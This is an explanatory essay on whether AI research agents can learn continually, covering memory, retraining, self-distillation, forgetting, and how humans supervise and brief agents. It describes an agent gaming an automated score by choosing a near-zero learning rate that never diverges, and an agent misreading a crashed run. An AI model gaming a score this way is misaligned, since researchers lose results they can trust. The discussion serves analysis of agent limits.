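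A log would not have prevented other failures. One agent, running in Claude Code with Opus 4.5, was waiting for a training run that had crashed. The run's output had stopped at 12:57 p.m., and over the next eight hours the agent checked the file at least six times and remarked that the time was stuck. It kept waiting because it decided that the computer was probably holding back the output. A log would not have helped because the agent already had the information it needed but misinterpreted it.

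Agents also often made the log less useful by changing several things at once or altering how they measured the result, so that one experiment could not be compared with the next. Autoresearch prevents some of this by restricting what the agent may edit. According to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), the file that prepares the data stays fixed so that experiments remain comparable.

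Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave some agents a short description of the withheld method's main idea. Those agents still failed to beat the existing methods, which suggests that carrying out the idea was harder for them than finding it. These were models from 2025, and engineering has improved since then, but the newer agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also stuck to their early approach. For attempts lasting about a day, this again favours Greenblatt's explanation, weak agency, over lost context.

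Running more copies of an agent may not produce more varied ideas. In more than 20 attempts at one of the tasks, every agent proposed the same basic recipe under a different name. A shared record might help later agents notice the repetition. The usual grid might not, because RankEvolve measures variety by comparing the text of programs, and two scripts can look different while using the same idea.

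### When the score has to change

All the evolutionary searches depend on an automated evaluator, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve therefore can't be used for work that requires manual experiments. The evaluator must also be fast enough for the number of samples the search needs. FunSearch needed millions of samples from its model, and each evaluation could take no more than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so evaluating each candidate can take about 100 hours of computing.

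A reliable score can substitute for a lot of project context, as the test suites did in the compiler and Bun projects, because it measures how well a stored program serves the project's current purpose. When that purpose changes, the old score no longer measures how useful the program is.

Suppose the group with the diverging training run sets up an automated search that scores each candidate by how many steps it completes before the loss spikes. An agent soon discovers that a learning rate close to zero gives a perfect score, because a model that barely changes never diverges, even though it also barely learns. The group switches to measuring the loss after a fixed amount of computing, which makes the old ranking nearly useless. Rescoring 1,000 stored programs at 100 hours of computing each would take 100,000 hours.

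The group also needs a record of why it abandoned the first score, or a later agent may propose it again. A program database has no natural place for this, since its entries are all solutions to one fixed problem. Engram's Digest or AiScientist's plans could hold such an explanation. But the tests of both systems kept the same measure of success throughout, so the results don't show whether agents can tell from their records that they are pursuing the wrong measure.

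The informal essay *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes testing new models by asking them to reproduce an old workshop paper, but notes that real automated research would also require learning over multiple experiments. When an agent reproduces a paper, the original researchers have already decided which question was worth asking and what would count as an answer.

People who use AlphaEvolve often have to work out for themselves what the search should aim for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how subject experts used the system on mathematical problems. Many details of what they wanted became clear only after they saw early results. They spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer the search towards valid solutions, while the database continued to accumulate programs.

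## Updating the weights from a laboratory's own records

An agent benefits from a digest of failed attempts only if it opens the digest and identifies the relevant part. A laboratory could instead train its model on the same records, so that every new instance starts with that information. Training a released model on a few months of one group's logs and notes is harder than the training AI companies routinely do before release, because models learn slowly from small amounts of text and can lose older abilities.

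### Patel's case for changing the weights

Patel argued for updating weights this way in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He starts with the strategy he thinks AI companies are following. They train a model on millions of tasks that software can check, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. They are betting that if the model learns quickly enough within a session, and its context window can hold an employee's first six months of experience, nobody needs to put that experience into the weights.

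Patel doesn't think a company can keep extending a key-value cache as its model learns from more and more users. He also thinks storing everything is a poor way to learn. People compress their experience, and he thinks this helps them generalise. A model's memory of its context reminds him of the few people who can recall tables of random numbers years later.

The storage argument is weaker for one research group than for a company with millions of users, because the group's instances could share the 12 TB of cache that a year of one person's experience would need. The compression argument matters more for research. An experienced researcher may have turned twenty failed restarts into a sense of what usually goes wrong, whereas a context window holds them as twenty separate facts. The results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models can do some of this too, but only within a session.

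Patel also considers it wasteful that running models for users does almost nothing to improve them, even though he estimates that it takes 30 to 50 percent of an AI company's computing. Only real use reveals what happens inside customers' organisations and which mistakes a model tends to make there. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more case studies but is never allowed to take an internship.

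He argues that more training before release won't fill this gap unless the training software can replay a task many times. A thousand agents can attempt the same coding problem in identical copies of a repository. But Amazon would block them if they all tried to use its checkout, and nobody can rerun an election to find out which decision won it. AI research falls somewhere in between, because a laboratory can repeat a five-minute training run as often as it likes but can't replay a year of its own decisions.

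### How far behind the weights would be

People who think periodic retraining is enough consider the laboratory as a whole rather than a single model. Each new model trains on text written since the last one, and the laboratory can add its own records, including notes its agents kept in the meantime. A laboratory that does this already learns continually in the broad sense of the term. Some of this training happens without any planning, since people who publish their notes and code can expect later models to have trained on them.

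The weakness of this view is the delay. Suppose a laboratory retrains its model every three months and needs two months to get from the data cutoff (the date of the newest training text) to release. The weights are two months out of date on the day of release, and five months out of date just before the next model replaces them. In general,

shortest delay = *L*, longest delay = *L* + *R*,

where *L* is the time from cutoff to release and *R* is the time between releases. At 100,000 tokens a day, the estimate used earlier for a year of experience, one worker's gap is 6 to 15 million tokens. That is too much for a window of 1 million tokens, so notes would have to cover most of it. On the last day of a six-month project, the weights would contain somewhere between the first month and the first four.

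Two months is also optimistic for a full retraining. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of May 2025, nine months earlier. With that delay and a new model every three months, the gap would be 27 to 36 million tokens.

Smaller updates could be much faster. If a laboratory updated its model once a week and each update took three days, the weights would be three to ten days behind. The records missing from the weights would total at most 1 million tokens, which just fits in today's context windows. Frequent retraining could therefore be combined with long context, so that neither has to hold six months of work alone. But this requires a method that can learn from a week's records about fifty times a year without damaging the model.

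### Turning documents into training material

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new documents. It can fail almost completely when the collection is small. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-tuning with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and short passages from a reading test. The model could answer questions about the passages when they were in its context. Without them in context, it answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and only 33.5 percent after fine-tuning on a passage.

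Updating a model's weights from a laboratory's own records is difficult partly because models need to see a fact stated in many different ways to learn it. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang and Band, 2024) puts the number at hundreds to thousands, but a laboratory's log may record a failed restart only once, in one line.

Their solution is to have a language model rewrite a small collection of documents into a much larger one before training. The software picks out the people, things and ideas in each document and prompts the model to write new texts about how they are connected. For the diverging run, one text might explain how the learning rate relates to the layer with rising values, and another how that layer responded to different data. Yang (2026), in *Continually self-improving AI*, reports that this method turned 1.3 million tokens of documents into 455 million tokens of training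 text. A model trained on that text improved 80 percent as much as it would have with the documents available to consult.

That is 350 synthetic tokens for every real one. At the same ratio, three months of one worker's experience would become about 3 billion tokens, and a hundred workers' about 315 billion. Companies train leading models on trillions of tokens, so a large laboratory could train on this much from time to time. But rewriting also repeats errors. If the learning rate is wrongly blamed in the log, the model will be trained on that conclusion in hundreds of different forms.

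Zweiger and colleagues' method, SEAL, trains a model to write better training material for itself. The model reads a passage and writes down what follows from it, which the researchers call a self-edit. They fine-tune a copy of the model on the self-edit, then test that copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. They use reinforcement learning to train the model to write the kinds of self-edits that led to the best answers. They also tried training on 200 passages at once.

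| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds of training, the small model wrote slightly more useful notes for itself than GPT-4.1, a much larger model, wrote for it. It still got more than half of the questions wrong, although it could easily understand the passages when they were in its context.

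SEAL did better at puzzles from an early version of ARC-AGI, where a self-edit chooses how to vary the examples and how to train on them. It succeeded 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent before the model had learned to write self-edits and 0 percent with in-context learning. But the researchers used only eight test puzzles, and they had picked ones they knew a very small model could solve after the right training.

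SEAL would be hard to use on a research log. Scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds even with these small models, because the software has to train and test a copy of the model. Scoring also requires questions with known answers, which logs don't come with. Zweiger and colleagues suggest the model could write its own questions, but an agent that has misunderstood an experiment may write questions based on that misunderstanding.

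### Learning from a better-informed copy

A laboratory could also train its agents on how people respond to their work. A researcher's decision to accept an agent's code change can count as a reward, and a decision to reject it as a penalty. These decisions reflect real judgments of the work, but they carry little information, because a rejection after fifty steps doesn't identify which step was wrong.

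Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a way to get more information from each attempt. The model tries a task, and a teacher model grades every token of the attempt. Ordinary fine-tuning also gives feedback on every token, but on text the model didn't write, so it doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes.

The teacher doesn't have to be a larger model. It can be the same one with extra information in its context, such as the notes on how each restart ended. Training then minimises

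KL( *π*(*y* | *x*) ‖ *π*(*y* | *x*, *c*) ).

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the response, *c* is the extra information, and *π* gives the probability of each response. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the uninformed copy's predictions are from those of the informed one. If training works, the model behaves without the notes much as it did with them. This is close to what Patel wants, since the training moves what a model learned in context into its weights.

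Hübotter (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation*, claims that the method enables continual learning from arbitrary data. He mentions a tool, similar to Claude Code, that updates the model's weights and has more than 3,000 stars on GitHub. The stars show that programmers are interested, but not that their agents get better over months.

There is also evidence that the method can harm habits that research depends on. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with a better-informed teacher showed fewer signs of checking, backtracking and hedging, even after allowing for shorter answers. A likely reason is that a teacher that already has the answer has little reason to check or hedge. If the teacher starts with the information that bad data caused the divergence, it goes straight to the data. The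 model may learn to do the same with the next divergence, which could have a different cause.

### Trained caches

Another method trains a key-value cache instead of the weights. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) start with a small trainable cache, which they call a Cartridge. The model generates questions about a document and answers them, one chunk at a time if the document is long. Training then adjusts the cache until the model answers as it would with the text in its context.

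The self-quizzing was essential. When the researchers trained a cache only to predict the document's text, the model could recite the text perfectly with 107 times less memory than an ordinary cache, but it became worse at answering other kinds of questions about the document. With self-quizzing, the model matched in-context learning on long documents while using 38.6 times less memory on average.

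In one test, a model with a window of about 130,000 tokens translated from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a textbook of 484,000 tokens. Its translations were clearly better with a Cartridge trained on the whole book than with as much of the book as would fit in the window. Separately trained Cartridges also worked together, so a laboratory might load one for its code and another for its experiment log. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) applies Cartridges to large document collections and gives the usual compression as 10 to 100 times.

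If the 38.6-fold saving held for much longer texts, the cache for six months of one worker's experience would shrink from 5.9 TB to about 150 GB, roughly half the memory of a large chip. That is a big assumption, because 18 million tokens is 37 times the length of the Kalamang textbook. A Cartridge also takes far more computing to make than an ordinary cache, which is more worthwhile for a finished book that many people ask about than for a log that changes every hour.

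Because the weights stay fixed, a Cartridge can't damage the model's other abilities once someone removes it. Fine-tuning has no such protection.

### Keeping old abilities

Zweiger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one passage after another, retesting it on all the earlier passages after each update. Its accuracy on those passages declined gradually but didn't collapse, which is a small-scale example of catastrophic forgetting. A laboratory that updated its model every week would face the same problem, and the model might also lose skills unrelated to the laboratory's records.

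IBM describes three groups of remedies. The first is replay, in which the model trains on old material, or its own reconstruction of it, alongside the new. A laboratory could mix general text and last year's logs into each week's training. It would have to keep the old material, and each update would take more compute.

The second group limits how far training can change the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. The best-known example, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the training loss:

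total loss = loss on new material + *λ* Σ *Fᵢ*(*θᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

For each weight, *oᵢ* is the old value, *θᵢ* is the new value, and *Fᵢ* estimates how much earlier tasks depend on that weight. *λ* sets how strongly training protects what the model learned earlier. If *λ* is too small, the model forgets earlier tasks, and if it is too large, the model barely learns new ones.

The third group adds capacity for the new material. A common version is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, in which the software freezes a large table of weights and trains two thin tables whose product it adds to the large one. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, two tables of 8,192 by 16 contain 262,144 new weights, or 0.4 percent of the original number. The laboratory can remove the addition later. The drawback is that the added tables have limited capacity to learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a paper in the *‘continual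 learning’ directory*, states this tradeoff in its title. Zweiger and colleagues used LoRA for their updates, and their model still forgot earlier passages.

Other remedies check each update or repair the damage afterwards. *STABLE* (2025) tests each of SEAL's updates and rejects it or scales it down if it would do too much damage. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Thinking Machines uses an earlier version of the model as a teacher after the update, which restores lost behaviour while keeping the new knowledge. Both methods can protect only behaviour that somebody thinks to include in the tests or the retraining. A laboratory would notice if its model stopped writing working code, but it might not notice for months that the model had become less likely to question a surprising result.

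### Layers that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, presents a model whose blocks of weights update at different intervals while it is in use. Fast blocks adapt to recent text, and slow blocks rarely change. If an update overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it.

The researchers converted Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights and trained them on a further 15 billion tokens. The converted models did better than in-context learning and elastic weight consolidation at sorting texts, such as questions to a bank, into categories that arrived in stages. In a harder test, models learned to translate Kalamang and Manchu one after the other. In-context learning lost most of its gains when it had to handle both languages, but a version with memory that updated at three additional speeds nearly matched the results for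 learning each language separately.

These results on reducing forgetting are encouraging, but the tests involve two languages and a few sets of categories, not months of work. The new learning also doesn't necessarily last, since in one design the faster blocks return to their starting values when the context ends.

The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* builds on this research and on Titans, an earlier design by the same group. An overhang is ability that models cannot use yet because one piece is missing, in this case a way to move what they learn in the context window into their weights. The essay argues that if such a method works in large models, their abilities could improve suddenly because everything else is already in place.

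According to the essay, nobody knows whether these methods will scale, and this is their main weakness. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, and the largest model that the Google group trained from scratch with the newer design had 1.3 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the larger of these takes up 2.6 GB, while leading models take up terabytes. Another obstacle described in the essay is that companies serve many users cheaply by running them all on the same weights, and would lose that saving if each user had separate weights. This is less of a problem for a laboratory than for most customers, because hundreds of agents could share one updated model.

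A commenter on the essay thinks the main shortage is data. The long texts that companies train on are mostly books and documents, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and learning from it. If that is right, the transcripts of a laboratory's own agents may be more useful training data than its finished papers.

### Training on a company's code and users

Companies have trained models on internal code for years. Google reported in 2022 that a code-completion model trained on its own codebase cut the time between builds and tests by 6 percent, in a comparison of more than 10,000 developers with a control group. Meta fine-tuned a similar assistant on its internal code and reported in 2023 that developers accepted 22 percent of its suggestions. Neither figure isolates the effect of training on internal code, because Google compared developers who had the tool with developers who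 didn't, and Meta's acceptance rate alone doesn't show how a model without that training would have done.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has come closer to what Patel describes. In 2025 it said it was training the model that suggests a programmer's next edit by using rewards based on whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. But the model was learning when to offer a small edit, and it had a huge number of quick decisions to learn from. A research group makes far fewer decisions and waits much longer for the results.

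Other uses remain claims or prospects. *What I learned this week* (Patel, 2026) suggests that the makers of coding products could train their own models on the finished changes that users accept, and so gain some of the abilities of the leading models behind those products. The overhang essay describes a future service in which companies pay for a model that keeps training on their code, documents and internal messages, but it reports no measured benefit.

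### Facts and judgment

Most tests of these methods measure whether a model can answer questions about a text, so they are better evidence about learning facts than about learning judgment. A laboratory would still benefit from having the facts in the weights, because an agent that knew halving the learning rate had failed in March wouldn't need to find that result in a log.

Training can also pass on things that nobody wrote down, as ChatGPT's recognition of Lee's style suggests. But to teach a model which experiment to try next, the records would have to include many cases showing what the group expected, what it did and how the choice looked months later. In a companion essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel argues that even fully trained models need far more material than people to learn one more skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming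 language. A laboratory that makes forty large training runs a year has forty examples of how such a decision turned out, and some of those results were due to luck.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* replies that nobody has to collect millions of examples for every job. AI systems could first become very good at AI research, which happens inside a data centre, and then invent an algorithm that learns from much less data. This is a fair answer for law or politics but doesn't help much with AI research itself, because it assumes that AI can already do the research that the shortage of examples is supposed to prevent. The reply works only if small, repeatable experiments are enough to find that algorithm, which is possible, since many improvements to learning algorithms show up in small models first.

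A laboratory could test how much judgment a model learns from being trained on its records. It could train a model on everything up to June, have it predict the outcomes of experiments from July to December, and compare those predictions with the ones the original model makes when given the same records in context. If the trained model did better only on questions about the past, it would have learned facts but not judgment.

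### Confidential and unreliable records

Much of the most useful material comes with restrictions. An AI company's customers may not allow it to train on their code, and a shared model trained on that code might reveal one customer's secrets to another. If the laboratory trained its public model on its own unreleased research, competitors could try to extract the ideas by questioning it, so the laboratory would need a separate internal model. Within the company, a team may have results that others are not supposed to see. Software can check a user's permissions before it opens a file, but it can't easily restrict who uses knowledge mixed into shared weights.

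Research records also contain many mistakes, such as changes marked "keep" in Autoresearch's log because of a lucky result, and the ResearchGym agent's excuses for waiting on a crashed run. A model trained to imitate these records would learn the mistakes along with the methods. Training only on successful attempts would remove much of this problem, but it would also remove the failures, and knowing about those is part of what makes an experienced researcher valuable. Someone has to separate the sensible failed attempts from the errors, and the people able to do that are usually busy with their next project.

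Correcting a mistake is harder as well. A researcher can delete a wrong line from a notes file in a minute, and the next session will start without it. Once a model has been trained on the same error, it may affect answers that don't mention it, and the laboratory has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version and lose everything learned since. Gabe Goodhart of IBM points out that companies trust today's models partly because their weights stay the same, so what worked yesterday should work today. A research group also needs to compare experiments, and if its agents' weights change every week, it can't be sure whether a result changed because of the new method or the new agent.

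## Human researchers as the keepers of project context

While its agents' weights stay fixed, a research group can rely on people to remember some of the project's history. In the case of the diverging training run, a researcher who was there in March already knows that halving the learning rate failed. She can tell the agent in one sentence, and she will notice if it starts trying the same thing again. Agents can then do most of the work without continual learning, but the time people spend briefing and checking them reduces the human time saved.

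### Who decides and who carries out

A person chooses the problem and tells the agent what the group wants, what the group has already tried and what to leave alone. The agent reads the files, writes the code and runs the experiments. The person watches for wrong assumptions by the agent, such as treating two logs as comparable when the runs used different data, and judges whether the result is convincing.

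The AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar split in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, perhaps because experts write better briefs or bring tasks that are easier to hand over. These users came from many occupations, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar split among its own staff. They supply the goal but no longer the method, and Claude's judgment about goals still has large gaps.

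OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its researchers' use of agents into categories from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which lists more than sixty tasks under six headings: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August 2026, the researchers' use of agents grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the tokens the agents produced. Token counts are a poor measure of agents' role in planning, because a decision to cancel a project can fit in one sentence, while building one takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

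Some context has begun to move from people to agents. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions have moved to another channel run by people. Troubleshooting knowledge is easier to move than most context because much of it is also in the code and logs.

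### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

By its own measurements, OpenAI had an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

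The agents still needed a lot of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier made these judgments, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Open-ended research often has an uncertain outcome, so the figure may be a poor guide to the work that interests Patel and Lee most. It also counts a one-line reply the same as an afternoon spent fixing the project.

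Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rates its AI research and development on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, the AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5, where the AI would also identify the problem and decide what needed doing.

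The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

A Claude model may overrate Claude's work or share its blind spots. The records are also incomplete. If a researcher talks a colleague out of a bad plan over lunch, the conversation doesn't appear in Slack, so the raters can't count it. The index could therefore understate what people contribute, for the same reason that agents lack project context: some of it is never written down. Because a person supervises every task that Claude "leads", 26 percent is not the share of research that Anthropic could do without people.

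Outsiders can't easily check either company. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

### Supplying context or correcting errors

OpenAI doesn't report why people intervened, so we can't tell how often they were supplying project context. Suppose a researcher sends the agent three messages while it works on the diverging run. She reminds it not to touch the shared data loader, points out that it is reading last week's log, and asks for three more restarts because one success could be luck. Only the reminder about the data loader supplies project context. An agent with better memory wouldn't need that reminder, but even one with perfect memory could still open the wrong log or trust a lucky restart.

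According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an internal Anthropic study from October 2026 found that agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. This leaves the same question open, because some agents may have needed a fact that only one person knew, while others may have been waiting for approval or for someone who was away.

A company could sort its researchers' interventions in an agent's work by asking whether a skilled newcomer with the same files as the agent would also have intervened. If so, the agent needed better judgment or more care. If only someone who had worked on the project would have known to intervene, the agent needed more context.

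The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues allows a rough version of this test, because the graders had worked on the same questions for months. One agent had to find a way to control a language model's personality by changing its weights. The other had to design an alarm that would warn when new data had made a model less accurate, for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The original authors wrote the questions and deliberately gave no hints about promising approaches. The second column below is an interpretation of their reviews.

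| Fault | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Tested warning signals that the grader already knew don't work | Project context |
| Missed what the original personality project was for | Project context |
| Exceeded the page limit | Keeping an instruction it had received |
| Concluded from a few failed signals that no signal could work | Sound reasoning |
| Measured a trait by counting words typical of the text it had trained on | Better experimental design |
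| Rewrote a rival method although its code was public | Looking for the code |

Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on the alarm, knew from experience that the alarm's signals fail and could have saved the agent some effort. But the agent had enough time. It rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and still had 110 hours before the original deadline. Nguyen mainly objected to the leap from a few failures to a claim of impossibility, which he called a "proof by example" fallacy. Avoiding that error doesn't require knowing the project's history.

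Context mattered more for the other paper. Its grader, David Africa, said the agent had missed the point of his team's work, which was partly to give people a space to search when they design future personas. He also complained in his review that the agent's method solved no clear problem. An agent that knew what the group wanted might have aimed at something more useful. But Africa had other serious objections, including an arbitrary choice of personality traits and the circular word count, both of which the agent's own AI reviewer had questioned.

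Kirgis and colleagues also tested the effect of lost context by accident, when a software fault forced them to reset the agents' sessions 14 times in the alarm project and five times in the personality project. Each reset left the agent with its files and a short summary of the error. They saw no difference in the quality of the papers or the kinds of failure. The run with more resets scored one point lower, but the two papers had different graders and different questions, so the gap is weak evidence that resets lowered quality.

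The researchers stepped in three times during the runs, to fix the software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable writing. None of this gave the agents project context, so the experiment can't show how much context would have helped. Someone could find out by repeating it with a second agent that gets an hour of the original author's time at the start. On the present evidence, missing context explains some of the wasted effort and part of the personality paper's lack of purpose, but not the worst faults in either paper.

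### When explaining takes longer than doing

Briefing an AI assistant can take more time than it saves, especially for someone who already knows the project well. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working in their own repositories, where they had worked for five years on average. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each of 246 tasks. Developers took 19 percent longer with the tools. They had expected to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20 percent.

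The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers already knew well, and some developers said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the repository. This fits the idea that context was hard to pass on. METR treated it as one of several possible causes, along with unreliable output and overconfidence in the tools, and the trial could not separate their effects.

The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much. METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI sped developers up instead. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the real savings were probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without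 it. Those may have been the tasks where AI helped most.

The gap between how fast the developers were and how fast they thought they were has held up better. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions, when discussing Anthropic's risk report, that calibrated survey answers are hard to get, so companies' surveys of their own staff deserve some caution.

### How much human time an agent saves

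Suppose a task takes a researcher 8 hours. Briefing an agent and checking its work takes 2 hours. The agent succeeds half the time, and the researcher redoes the failures by hand. If *H* is the time by hand, *b* the time for briefing and checking, and *p* the agent's chance of success, then

expected human time = *b* + (1 − *p*)*H* = 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 hours.

The speed-up is 8 / 6, or 1.33. An agent that does half the tasks successfully saves only a quarter of the researcher's time. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

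| Change | Expected human time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 hours | 1.33 |
| Briefing and checking take 1 hour | 5 hours | 1.60 |
| Briefing and checking take 4 hours | 8 hours | 1.00 |
| The agent succeeds 80% of the time | 3.6 hours | 2.22 |
| The agent succeeds 25% of the time | 8 hours | 1.00 |
| The task takes 4 hours by hand | 4 hours | 1.00 |
| The task takes 40 hours by hand | 22 hours | 1.82 |

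Delegating saves time only if *pH* is greater than *b*, so longer tasks benefit more if *b* stays at 2 hours. But 2 hours is not much time for briefing and checking a week's work. If that takes 10 hours, the speed-up on the 40-hour task falls back to 1.33.

Interventions reduce the speed-up. If half of the successful attempts in the original example need another hour of help, the expected time rises to 6.25 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.28. Poor checking makes the speed-up look larger. A researcher who misses one failure in five redoes fewer tasks and seems to have a speed-up of 1.54, but a tenth of all the results are wrong and nobody knows which.

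Even an agent that never failed would leave the researcher with 2 hours of work out of 8, so the speed-up could not exceed 4. More generally, if a share *s* of the work stays human and agents make the rest *a* times faster,

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *a*).

The speed-up stays below 1/*s* however large *a* becomes. If humans do a quarter of the work, agents that are ten times faster give a speed-up of 3.1, and infinitely fast ones would give 4. If humans do a tenth, the limit is 10. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says it has run into a textbook case, because human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

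The limit applies to human hours per unit of work, not directly to how much a laboratory discovers, since agents can run overnight and try experiments nobody would have had time for. The human share can also change. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and warns that progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments.

METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic suggests that the speedup employees report from AI can be much larger than the speedup in model development. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people. In informal Slack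 polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

A human bottleneck or a shortage of computing power could produce a gap like that, but METR's first trial suggests that some of those employees overestimated the benefit. The 1.9 figure is also uncertain, because METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

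### Losing touch with the project

All these calculations assume that the researcher keeps her knowledge of the project. She got it by reading logs and debugging failed runs, work she now gives to agents. Naur thought programmers form their theory of a program by building it, and someone who only approves changes may never form one. After six months, she might still be the person everyone asks about the training run, but know little about it beyond the agents' summaries.

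There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that in some Anthropic teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week. People in those teams presumably leave much of it unread. They may still understand their projects just as well, because a manager can understand a project without reading every line, and much of an agent's output is routine. Anthropic's study used staffing data, usage records, surveys and 17 interviews, but didn't test what people knew.

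The clearest report of lost learning comes from a law firm, one of 58 Anthropic customers covered in HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*. Junior lawyers there had fewer chances to learn drafting once AI wrote the first version of some documents, so the firm had junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together. A research group could similarly have junior and senior researchers review failed experiments together, which would give the senior researcher a reason to say what she noticed in the loss curve.

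Laboratories need junior researchers who can become the next keepers of project context. From January 2025 to June 2026, the share of beginners among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, according to iXBT. The company was growing quickly and changing in other ways, so AI may not be the main cause. But if other laboratories also hire fewer beginners, fewer people will spend years becoming the colleague who remembers why something failed. The decline of OpenAI's office hours could have a similar effect, since the people who ran them also learned about their colleagues' problems.

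Agents can also bring people closer to the work. Business Today reports that the number of code changes by Anthropic's managers doubled, so some people who had mostly supervised others were now working on the code themselves. A researcher can also ask an agent to explain an unfamiliar part of a project, which is quicker than finding the colleague who wrote it. But a researcher who has lost touch with the project is less likely to notice when the explanation is wrong.

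A laboratory could measure the loss of understanding by having researchers do a random selection of experiments by hand and delegate the rest. Some months later, it could ask them to predict the results of new experiments and explain old failures in both groups, without help from an agent. If they did much worse on the delegated work, delegating would have saved time but left them with a poorer understanding of it.

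Even a moderate loss could cancel the gain in the original example. Suppose the researcher now needs 3 hours instead of 2 for briefing and checking, because she has to rediscover what the agent should know, and 10 hours instead of 8 to redo a failed task. Her expected time is then 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 hours, the same as when she did everything herself.

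## What better continual learning would change

An agent that remembered the project would save the researcher time. Suppose she spends half of her 2 hours of briefing and checking telling the agent what the group has already tried. If the agent kept that knowledge but still succeeded half the time, the 8-hour task would take 5 hours of her time instead of 6. If experience also raised its success rate to 80 percent, the task would take 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6 hours. In this example, getting better at the work saves more than twice as much time as remembering facts.

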